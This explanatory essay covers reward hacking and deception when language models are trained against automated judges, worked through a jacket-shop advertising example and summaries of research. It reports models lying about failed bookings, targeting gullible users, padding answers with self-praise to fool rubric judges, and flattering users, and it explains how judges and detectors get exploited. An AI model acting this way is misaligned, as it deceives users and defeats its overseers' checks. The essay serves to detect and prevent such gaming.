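In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a model try to persuade a buyer to view a house with five known features, such as a garage or a quiet location. They measured deception as *belief misalignment*, or how far the conversation moves the buyer's beliefs away from the truth. This covers paltering (misleading with true statements) as well as falsehoods. Suppose a reader first thinks the jacket has a 30% chance of keeping out a storm, and the accurate phrase "Tested in heavy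 rain" raises this to 80%. Because the jacket leaks in heavy rain, the phrase has moved the reader's belief 50 percentage points further from the truth.

On 60 dialogues, this measure matched human ratings of deception better than four others did, with a correlation of 0.79. Some of the training results follow. KTO learns from outputs marked as good or bad, and PPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning.

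| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, for task reward alone | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, for task reward and low deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, for low deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

From the first row to the last, deception falls by more than three quarters and task reward falls by a quarter. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice in performance, which understates the loss. But honesty may not have caused the drop in task reward. KTO training for task reward alone also ended at 0.40, so something about the training seems to have hurt performance whether or not it penalised deception. Adding the demand for low deception to KTO training reduced belief misalignment from 0.44 to 0.29 and left task reward almost unchanged.

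Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues gave an even better trade-off, halving deception with almost no loss in performance. Scores varied widely between dialogues, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The courtroom results suggest that the benefit of good examples would fade if the seller were later trained on sales alone.

This makes honest examples a sensible first step for the shop, before it adds a penalty or a gate and starts training on clicks. The shop can then estimate how many more clicks honest advertisements could get by having a good copywriter write a few dozen and running them beside the policy's own. If the copywriter's advertisements get clearly more clicks, the policy can still improve while staying honest, and loosening the rule would be the wrong way to get those clicks.

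## How a built-in rule gets gamed

A penalty or a gate acts on the judge's verdict, so the policy earns reward for any text the judge approves, including dishonest text. The model doesn't have to intend this, because training makes whatever scored well more likely, and some texts score well by mistake.

### Texts that the judge wrongly accepts

Suppose the starting model writes 1,000 drafts about the jacket, 900 honest and 100 dishonest. The judge misses 10 of the dishonest ones, in line with the shop's audit, and flags none of the honest ones. With a gate, the 90 drafts the judge catches receive zero reward. The honest drafts receive a reward of 3.4 and the missed ones 4.2, so training at β = 0.2 makes the missed drafts about 55 times more common relative to the honest ones.

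| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the judge passes | 91% | 100% |
| Drafts that are dishonest | 10% | 38% |
| Dishonest drafts that the judge misses | 10% | 100% |

As with the filter, the pass rate improves while honesty gets worse. The audited miss rate of 10% no longer applies, because the policy has stopped writing the falsehoods the judge can catch.

This happens only if the judge makes the same mistake every time it sees the same wording. If it misses a wording only now and then, training still discourages that wording.

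Experiments suggest that many of a judge's mistakes repeat. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. The reward came from a *rubric*, a weighted checklist like the one the shop uses for voice, but with separate criteria for each question. One judge applied the rubric during training. Three stronger models from different companies formed a *held-out judge*, which applied the same rubric to the same answers but whose scores were never used in training.

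With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so by the end most of the apparent new progress came from exploiting the judge's errors.

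A stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept the share between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria for medical questions, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. Yet training against GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many wrong credits. A modest difference between judges in an audit can therefore become a large one under training.

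The panel is also made up of models, so it may share some errors with the judges it checks. But HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by doctors, showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted over 53,000 wrong credits into three kinds of mistake, each of which a jacket judge could make:

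| Mistake | Share | Jacket example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36% | An advertisement has to give the delivery charge, and the judge passes "€49 plus delivery" |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 35% | An advertisement has to warn about long rain, and the judge passes "water-resistant" because it seems to imply the warning |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29% | The fact sheet supports "water-resistant", and the judge passes "waterproof" |

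The proportions were almost the same for the weak and strong judges, so the shop can write test cases of each kind before training starts.

The held-out score can also fall. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, graded a model every 20 training steps with both its training judge and a stronger one. On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had dropped about 22 points by step 600, while the training judge's score kept improving. A fixed bias in either judge would shift all of that judge's scores equally, so it can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. The stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much per word, which is why developers train against cheap judges. Rewarding a random subset of the criteria at each step made the drop smaller but didn't prevent it.

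*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from New York University and Meta, shows that an answer can score highly with little or no substance. In one training recipe, a small model first imitated a stronger model instructed to maximise the rubric score, then learned from the rubric score directly. After 600 steps, it averaged 0.83 out of 1 on science questions, but three quarters of its answers contained claims about their own quality. When asked for a physics derivation, the model described its answer as "at least 7000 words long", added "The response meets the rubric criteria", and got full marks without deriving anything.

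The team had the same judge model regrade the suspicious answers, this time with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, then to 0.40 after further checks removed credit for quotations that were missing or were only headings. Since the judge model was the same, much of the fault lay in the developers' original instructions. The inflated scores also weakened the training signal. For 41% of prompts, all eight answers got full marks, so the rubric did not reward real answers more than empty ones.

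A second recipe avoided most of this. Instead of supplying finished answers to copy, the stronger model guided the small model word by word on the small model's own drafts. Keyword matching found claims of quality in only 1.7% of the resulting answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the copied answers in the first recipe contained some self-praise, which the reward then amplified. The shop should therefore keep lines like "Every word checked against our fact sheet" out of its example advertisements. It can also require the judge to cite a line of the fact sheet for every claim it marks as supported, and use software to confirm that the line exists.

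Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would miss problems the rubric doesn't cover. When a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the panel using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts. When the panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by about 1.1 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

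Mahmoud and colleagues think the reason is that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded avoiding something. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. Their evidence is only correlational, but the jacket shop could easily make the same mistake. If it gave points for including a disclaimer, the policy could earn those points by adding "Terms apply" to every advertisement without disclosing the €9 delivery charge.

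The risk may be greater when a model writes the checklist. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to write scoring guides for questions that the supplied documents couldn't settle. Another model then tried to write high-scoring answers. On 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model had written the guide, an unsupported answer scored at least as high as an honest one. In one case, the documents reported no trials of whether the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19 infection, but the guide gave full credit on that point for stating a probability of 0.0%. An answer that gave this figure scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

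A scoring guide for jacket advertisements might similarly give points for stating how breathable the fabric is, even though nobody has measured it. Someone who knows the fact sheet should read the guide before training starts. Qin and colleagues found that guides written to match the correct list of permitted claims never rewarded an unsupported answer on 45 of the hardest tasks. *RubricArmor* (2026) is an attempt to automate such repairs.

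### From false claims to misleading ones

When a rule removes the reward for one kind of text, the policy moves to the best-paid text that remains. These click rates for the jacket show how far it might have to move before honesty pays best:

| What the judge can catch | Best-paid text that passes | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Stays dry in any storm" (false) | 4.2% |
| False statements | "Tested in heavy rain" (paltering) | 4.2% |
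| Also paltering | "Storm? What storm?" (vague) | 3.8% |
| Also vague hints | "Yours for €49" (omits delivery) | 3.7% |
| Also omissions | "Keeps off a shower, fits in a pocket" (honest) | 3.6% |

A rule against false statements alone would change the wording and leave readers just as badly informed.

The most direct evidence for this shift comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

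The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and veto harmful ones before they entered the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings but began to talk people out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The users still didn't learn that the booking had failed, and the new behaviour was harder for a judge to recognise as harmful.

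Other studies show that models often mislead without lying outright, though they don't show that a rule caused it. In bargaining tests by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, agents from all five models scored well below the midpoint for honesty when only they had private information. According to the main judge, they rarely lied outright but regularly made misleading claims or withheld useful facts. A second judge classed more of the statements as outright lies, so the classification depends partly on the judge.

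Models with no rule to get around may both leave out facts and make things up. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* sorted about 4,000 lies by AI customer-service agents. Of these, 88% of the lies about security deposits and 86% of those about vehicle recalls left out information. In every area except debt collection, at least 82% of the lies also involved an invented company policy.

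The obvious response is to score the impression a text leaves as well as its statements. *DECOR* (2026) examines a text for facts it withholds, distorts or blurs, and for changes of subject. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) treats fabrication, omission and paltering as separate mechanisms. The shop's check already includes a step for implied claims. But people agree much less about vague or evasive texts than about false ones, so with each move down the table, the policy produces texts that the shop's judge scores less reliably.

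Better honest copy makes the rule easier to enforce, because the shop only has to catch evasions that get more clicks than its best honest text. If a copywriter found an honest line with a click rate of 3.9%, neither the vague text nor the omission would still be worth writing.

### Stock phrases in place of a voice

Text A loses 0.15 on the voice checklist because it doesn't address the reader as "you". "For you: water-resistant and light enough for a pocket" scores 1.00 and is still under ten words. If the shop's objective adds half a click point for each full point of voice score above the floor, the two extra words add 0.075 points to any text that lacks them. The policy may then start every advertisement with "For you:", and an editor who might approve any one of them would reject fifty in a row.

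Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted this kind of weakness. They added 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They tested each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight combinations, a small model learned to supply the feature, and its score with the bonus kept climbing while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. The model did not learn to game the bonus for blessings in the instruction task or for the fixed format in the health task, possibly because it rarely produced those features by chance.

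On the instruction task, gaming began at about step 116 for particular words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. The model found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. A model trained for a brand will therefore probably overuse the phrases editors like, since approved copy is full of them.

The model that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7% on a strict test of following instructions, against 33.3% for one trained without a planted preference. This damage was easy to miss because the model scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a model compares answers, with 10.5 against 8.5. A judge's real preferences are probably weaker and more mixed than the planted ones, so in practice gaming may take longer to appear and be harder to trace.

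A phrase that sounds candid can be as much of a shortcut to reward as one that sounds like the brand. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) reports a habit of this kind that nobody had planted. After training meant to make models more honest, the smallest model opened nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", followed by a phrase such as "I must disclose". Many of these answers were truthful, but the opening seemed to earn reward whatever followed.

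Scoring advertisements one at a time can't catch overused phrases, because overuse is visible only across the whole set. The shop could penalise overused phrases such as "For you:", as Baidu does. It should also show its editors batches of twenty or thirty advertisements instead of single ones. Keeping the bonus for voice small limits how much a stock phrase can raise an advertisement's score.

### Readers and products that get little checking

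A policy with information about each reader can break the honesty rule for only some of them. Suppose it sends "Stays dry in any storm" to the 2% of readers most likely to believe it, and honest advertisements to everyone else. Then 2% of the advertisements are false, and a random sample of 50 would contain no false ones 36% of the time. If the shop enforces honesty by limiting the average share of false advertisements, the policy can do this without exceeding the limit.

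Williams and colleagues produced this pattern in simulated therapy conversations. Most of the simulated users were independent people who rated sound advice highly. The other 2% rated the model highly when it encouraged a harmful habit, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave appropriate advice to the rest. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

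Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which could give developers false confidence.

Vetoing bad conversations helped more, but not reliably. The team tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid, but none was clearly best. In the therapy task, the judge could recognise much of the final model's behaviour as harmful, but the model had learned it from borderline conversations that the judge had let through.

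All the users were simulated, and the main model was small and is now old. However, the same kinds of harm appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small share of real users would reward harmful answers, which seems plausible in advertising too.

Lies can also work more often on trusting readers. Among the models that lied fairly often in the customer-service study, about 18% of lies succeeded with wary simulated customers and 58% with trusting ones. The models lied to both groups at about the same rate, but the test did not train them on whether their lies worked. A system that learns from sales would receive more reward for lying to trusting customers, so it could learn to treat them differently.

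The most direct protection is to withhold the information that makes targeting possible. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually can't target the weaknesses of individual paid raters, because it knows nothing about them. The shop could give its policy the product and the search words but not the reader's age or purchase history. It would lose some clicks from legitimate personalisation, and search words can still reveal a lot, for example when someone searches for the "best jacket for a storm trek".

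Products that rarely sell create a similar gap. The shop may have labelled 200 advertisements for the jacket but none for a rain hat that sells twice a month and has a three-line fact sheet. The judge's error rate for the hat is then unknown, and too few hats sell for complaints to reveal a problem. Until someone has completed the fact sheet and labelled a sample of the hat's advertisements, the shop should use a fixed text that a person has approved.

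### A new reward that outweighs an old restraint

Suppose the shop deducts 1.0 point for each false claim. A then scores 3.4 and B scores 3.2, so the policy chooses A. Later, another team adds a reward for taps on a "like" button, worth 0.2 points for A and 0.6 for B. A now scores 3.6 and B scores 3.8, so the policy switches to B, the false text, even though nobody has changed the honesty penalty.

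OpenAI described a failure of this kind in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

The update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no test that removes only the new reward. The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company can tell how much the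 ratings contributed.

A gate protects the jacket shop if the new reward goes inside it, so that a text with a false claim earns no reward for clicks or likes. With a fixed penalty, the shop has to recalculate the penalty's weight whenever it adds a reward. Here the weight would need to exceed 1.2, which is B's lead of 0.8 in clicks plus its lead of 0.4 in likes. The shop should also test all the changes together, since OpenAI's tests of individual changes did not reveal the problem.

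### Lie detectors in training

A judge that reads only finished text can't tell whether the model knew a claim was false. A lie detector estimates this from the model's internal activity. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested one as a training aid on models with up to 405 billion parameters.

Their detector is a simple classifier, trained on examples of honest and deceptive answers. It helps to decide which answers the training should reward:

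1. The detector checks a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same prompt.
2. If it flags an answer, an expensive, careful labeller scores that answer. Otherwise a cheap labeller does so.
3. The cheap labeller is easy to fool, so an undetected lie beats the truth about 73% of the time. A detected lie beats the truth only about 12% of the time.
4. A reward model learns from these choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores.

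The researchers simulated both labellers, which let them vary the detector's quality. The trained models were mostly honest when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. With a detector that caught 99%, the share of answers that were deceptive and escaped detection fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest, partly because the larger models were more honest before reinforcement learning began.

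Earlier work by Cundy and Gleave found that the policy also has to stay close to its starting model. The new study kept that distance fixed and fairly small, so its results apply only to training of that kind.

The detector's training examples also have to resemble the task. When the researchers trained it on a different set of lies, it helped almost as much against deception but raised many more false alarms. For one family of models, it wrongly flagged over 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. Rejecting every flagged answer controlled deception about as well, even with many false alarms and without an expensive labeller. But the researchers didn't measure whether the models lost other abilities, and a shop would want to know how much good copy such a detector suppresses.

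Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it, so the shop can't rely on the detector's readings to show that training has worked. The shop also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent out models may not provide.

### When people change the rule

The cases so far involve changing the texts to satisfy the rule, but employees can also change the rule itself. A manager who has to get the share of flagged texts under 2% can do it faster by loosening the check than by retraining the policy.

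Out of 10,000 new texts, 200 of them dishonest, the shop's judge flags 572. Suppose the manager raises the level of certainty that the judge needs before it flags a text:

| | Original threshold | Loosened threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest texts flagged | 180 | 100 |
| Honest texts flagged | 392 | 49 |
| Reported flag rate | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| Dishonest texts that pass | 20 | 100 |

The manager has met the target, but five times as many dishonest texts get through. Loosening a threshold can be reasonable, since more than two thirds of the original flags were false alarms. The shop can check whether the texts have become more honest by measuring the judge's errors again at the new threshold. With a miss rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the corrected estimate is (0.0149 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.005), or 2%, the same as before. Using the old error rates would give a negative number,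 a clear sign that someone has changed the check.

Rewriting the fact sheet is harder to spot. "Breathable, water-resistant and tested in heavy rain. Only 3 left at €49" had four violations. If an employee adds "breathable" and "suitable for heavy rain" to the sheet, only two remain, though the advertisement is the same. The check also fails claims that the sheet doesn't support, so the employee can't just delete the failed rain test. They have to write something false, and a change log will record who did it. Each entry should also point to a test report or an invoice, and people whose pay depends on clicks shouldn't be able to edit the sheet.

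Choosing a convenient judge can have just as large an effect. Qin and colleagues kept 45 scoring guides, the answers written to exploit them and the scores the same, and changed only the setup of the model that decided which answers were unsupported. The measured rate of successful exploitation was 33%, 76% and 67% with three different setups. They report this as a warning about their own figures, but an employee could use the same variation to pick a favourable result. The shop can prevent most of this by choosing the judge and its instructions before anyone sees the scores, and by rerunning the same labelled advertisements after every change. A lower violation rate on those unchanged texts would not mean that the policy had become more honest.

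Staff can also make a bad decision without gaming anything. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on those results and released the update. It has since committed to blocking a launch over concerns like the testers', even when user tests look good.

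## Checking the system before launch and after

Gaming shows up at different stages, so the shop needs checks before and during training, before launch, and for as long as the system runs. Each check misses some cases, and later checks catch some of those.

### Predicting which errors the policy will find

The shop's audit showed how often its judge passes dishonest texts, but not which of those errors the policy will exploit. Training can reward a bad text only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply two rates that a developer can measure before training: how often the starting policy writes each kind of bad text, and how often the judge wrongly passes it. They call the result *exposure*. For the jacket, it might look like this:

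| Text | Share of the policy's drafts | Share the judge passes | Rewarded drafts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stays dry in any storm" | 30% | 1% | 3 |
| "Tested in heavy rain" | 2% | 90% | 18 |
| "Storm? What storm?" | 0.2% | 100% | 2 |

The shop should fix "Tested in heavy rain" first because it has the highest exposure, even though the policy writes the storm claim more often and the judge misses the vague hint at a higher rate.

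Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that learned to solve maths problems, with another model as its judge. In 33 of their 36 main runs, they planted 14 known kinds of worthless answer in the small model's earlier training examples, because it almost never produced them by itself. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the kind of answer it exploited first had the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone correctly predicted that kind in only 6 runs, and the model's own habits alone did so in only 2.

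Exposure also gave the right prediction in nine of ten further runs: all six with only two kinds of planted answer, and three of the four where a rule made the judge reject one kind. Blocking the kind that had won before delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps out of 300, so fixing one error is not enough.

A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. One judge scored 97.9% on ordinary answers and another scored 93.3%, but on hard problems the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. All the exploitation happened on problems the model rarely solved, where a wrongly accepted answer stands out from its group and gets a larger update. For the shop, the riskiest products may be those whose fact sheets contain little information, because few honest drafts about them pass.

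The evidence comes from one small model, one subject and patterns that the researchers already knew. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and in some runs a different one later took over. The shop can draw a few thousand texts from its starting policy and have people read a sample of those the judge passes, but it can't measure an exploit that the policy has not yet produced.

### Repairing the checklist

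The checklist needs its own test. "Light jacket, fits pocket, you buy now" scores 1.00 for voice, though no editor would approve it.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automate the search for such texts. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. A second model, which doesn't see the criteria, confirms that the answer is bad. A third rewrites the criteria, and the new version replaces the old one only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves. This repeats for up to seven rounds. For the jacket, the third model might add the question "Does it read as natural English?"

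Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired checklists picked the known better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for checklists written in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out a bad answer. The gain came from better criteria rather than more of them, since the checklists hardly grew.

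Three small models trained on these checklists did best on 13 of 15 measures. That is only indirect evidence about gaming, because the study did not track the training judge's scores against those of a held-out judge. The method also needs many model calls. A mistake by the model that confirms failures can end up in the checklist, so an editor should approve each change.

### Varying the criteria during training

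Yang and colleagues, in *Rubric Dropout*, left the checklist unchanged but hid a random part of it at each training step. They scored all drafts for the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on steps where that criterion is hidden.

Hiding half the criteria raised the largest model's late-training score, as graded by the stronger judge, from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Hiding 30% to 50% worked best overall, while hiding 60% on the medical questions did slightly worse than hiding none. If two criteria are nearly the same, one can keep rewarding a trick while the other is hidden. Hiding similar criteria together added another 0.8 to 2.8 points. Almost every figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

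The shop shouldn't hide the honesty check this way. If it hid the check half the time, a false claim would earn its full click reward half the time. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always apply. The shop's voice checklist is also very short for this method, with five questions where theirs averaged nearly 30 criteria. They always kept at least three criteria, so the shop could hide at most two.

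Stopping training at the right time may matter more than hiding criteria. With no criteria hidden, the stronger judge's scores peaked at 31.2% and 67.5%, higher than the average scores late in training when criteria were hidden.

### Stopping when the judges part

The shop needs a held-out judge to find that peak. The warning sign is a change in the gap between the two judges, rather than the size of the gap. In the medical run, the gap widened from 29 points to 44.

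Suppose the shop saves its policy every 100 steps and has both judges check 1,000 texts for honesty each time:

| Step | Training judge passes | Held-out judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 84% |
| 100 | 92% | 89% |
| 200 | 95% | 92% |
| 300 | 97% | 90% |
| 400 | 99% | 85% |

Both scores rise until step 200, so the improvement is probably real. At step 300 the scores diverge, with the held-out score down two points, but chance could explain a drop of that size in samples this small. The shop should have people read the texts on which the judges disagree. By step 400, the held-out score is seven points below its peak, far more than chance would produce, so the shop stops training and goes back to the version from step 200.

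A simple summary is the rise in the training judge's pass rate minus the rise in the held-out judge's. By step 400, the training judge's rate has risen 11 points and the held-out judge's only 1, a difference of 10 points. *SeekJudge* (2026) uses this measure for models that learn to operate computer programs, with a rule-based test as the independent check. One judge's pass rate rose 30.1 points and the test's rose 5.1, a difference of 25.0 points. With the paper's own judge, the difference was only 4.2 points.

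Testing on new products with the same judge does not replace a check by people or a second judge. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that scores on held-out prompts rose along with training scores. This suggests that the model had not merely memorised its training prompts, but the same judge scored both sets, so exploiting a flaw in that judge would raise both scores. The paper acknowledges that it does not compare the judge's scores with those of people or a second judge.

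Training on the held-out judge would make it much less useful as a test, though some developers might want to because it is the better judge. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* shows why. Suppose one training recipe in ten produces an honest policy, and a test passes 90% of honest policies and 10% of dishonest ones. Out of 100 policies, 9 honest and 9 dishonest ones pass, so a policy that passes has a 50% chance of being honest. If developers instead train each policy to pass, and dishonest policies can easily learn to do so, the chance stays near 10%.

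The advantage depends on having some good policies among the candidates. If only 1% are honest and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a policy that passes still has only about a 2% chance of being honest. Choosing among many policies by the held-out judge's score also gradually favours those it overrates. If both judges wrongly accept a claim such as "Tested in heavy rain", comparing their scores won't reveal the error. People who haven't seen either judge's verdicts should therefore do the last check before launch.

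### Auditing by hand before launch

Suppose people read 300 randomly drawn texts and find no false claims. If 1% of all texts contained a false claim, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of texts read, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 texts with no false claims. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the exact number as 2,995.

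The limit rises quickly if the audit does find something:

| False texts found in 300 | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

The shop has to fix the sample size in advance. A policy that produces 1% false texts passes one audit in twenty by luck, so a shop that repeats a failed audit has an even chance of passing by the fourteenth attempt. The texts also need to be independent, because 300 small variations on 30 templates provide much less evidence than 300 separate texts.

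Auditing several versions of the policy requires reading more texts, because each version is another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) divides the permitted 5% risk of error among the versions. With ten versions, each gets 0.5%, and the shop needs 528 clean texts per version instead of 299 to show a violation rate below 1%.

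An audit counts only the falsehoods that readers recognise. If readers catch 80% of false texts, the 1% limit from a clean audit rises to 1.25%. They may catch far fewer cases of paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

Even if only 0.1% of texts are false, that means 1,000 in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures that small tests miss. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, then use the highest of those probabilities to forecast how likely the worst prompts in a much larger set are to produce it. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The shop could similarly generate many texts for each search phrase and look closely at the phrases that produce the most false claims.

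### Sampling by text and by audience

Suppose the policy has written 1,000 texts, and 10 of them are false. If those 10 attract the most clicks, the system may show them 300,000 times out of a million. An audit that samples texts at random would find that about 1% are false, though 30% of what people see is false.

Drawing by showings has the opposite weakness, since it can easily miss a text that is rarely shown. A false text about the rain hat, shown 50 times in that million, has only a 1.5% chance of appearing among 300 randomly drawn showings, compared with 30% in a random draw of 300 of the 1,000 texts. The shop should draw both kinds of sample, and a separate one for any group of readers that the policy can distinguish. Before launch, it can estimate the audience from past traffic, and after launch it can repeat the audit with real showings.

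*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily system of this kind at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. It measures the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. To find enough rare violations, the system samples more heavily from items that many people saw or that a risk model scored highly, then corrects the estimate for the unequal chances of selection. User reports were only weakly related to this measure, so a shop shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as proof of honesty.

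### A filter that training never sees

After launch, the shop should keep a filter whose judge was not used in training. The filter blocks some violations that the training judge misses, and the share of drafts it blocks shows whether the policy is changing.

Suppose the filter blocks 100 of 10,000 drafts in the first week and 300 in the sixth. Chance alone might move the weekly count by about 20 either way, so something has changed. The shop can run the current filter on the stored drafts from the first week. If it now blocks 300 of them, the filter or the fact sheet has changed. If it still blocks about 100, either the policy has got worse or the mix of products has changed. If the policy has got worse, the shop should return to an earlier version and find out what the training judge is missing. The filter's log therefore has to include the blocked drafts themselves, the product each one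 is for, and the versions of the policy and the filter.

This warning works only if the filter's verdicts stay out of the reward, because a policy trained on them learns to avoid blocks. Keeping the verdicts out is easiest when the policy learns from predicted clicks, because a blocked draft then doesn't need a live result. A system that learns directly from live clicks has to count a blocked draft as a failure, so it needs another judge to check a sample of the published texts.

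False alarms can also cause an apparent rise. When Dobi and colleagues see their measure jump, they label the same items again and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting the rise as real.

### A group of customers on unoptimised text

None of these checks shows whether customers end up worse off. For that, the shop can randomly assign one customer in ten to honest text that a copywriter wrote and no system optimised, and keep them on it for months. This is a *holdout group*. With 100,000 customers, the results might look like this:

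| Per 10,000 customers over three months | Optimised text | Holdout group |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 450 | 380 |
| Returns | 112 | 38 |
| Jackets kept | 338 | 342 |
| Unsubscribes | 300 | 180 |
| Complaints | 12 | 9 |

The optimised text brings more orders, but customers send so many jackets back that the shop gains nothing. The differences in returns and unsubscribes are too large to be chance, but those in kept jackets and complaints could be. The shop should count per customer rather than per order, because the two kinds of text may attract different buyers.

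*Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports an 11-month test of this design with 8.8 million inactive users of a delivery app, 10% of whom stayed on the company's standard messages. During the first four months, when marketers actively managed the system, the number of days on which users opened the app from a notification rose by 65.3%, but the number of days with a conversion rose by only 0.3% (± 0.24 points). In the remaining seven months, when the system ran alone, the gain in conversions was too small to distinguish from zero. A company that measured only opens would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

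Jeunen and colleagues work for the company that sells the system, and they report sales value but not returns or complaints. Another study of that vendor's technology, *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (2025), found 21% fewer unsubscribes than with rule-based messages over eight weeks in a financial app. So learning systems don't always increase unsubscribes, and the shop has to measure the effect of its own system.

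A test lasting a few weeks may be too short to judge these rules. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that long-run effects are rarely the opposite of short-run ones, but listed content quality as one of the exceptions. For example, Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The same may well be true of rules about honesty and voice, so a short test could make a useful rule look harmful.

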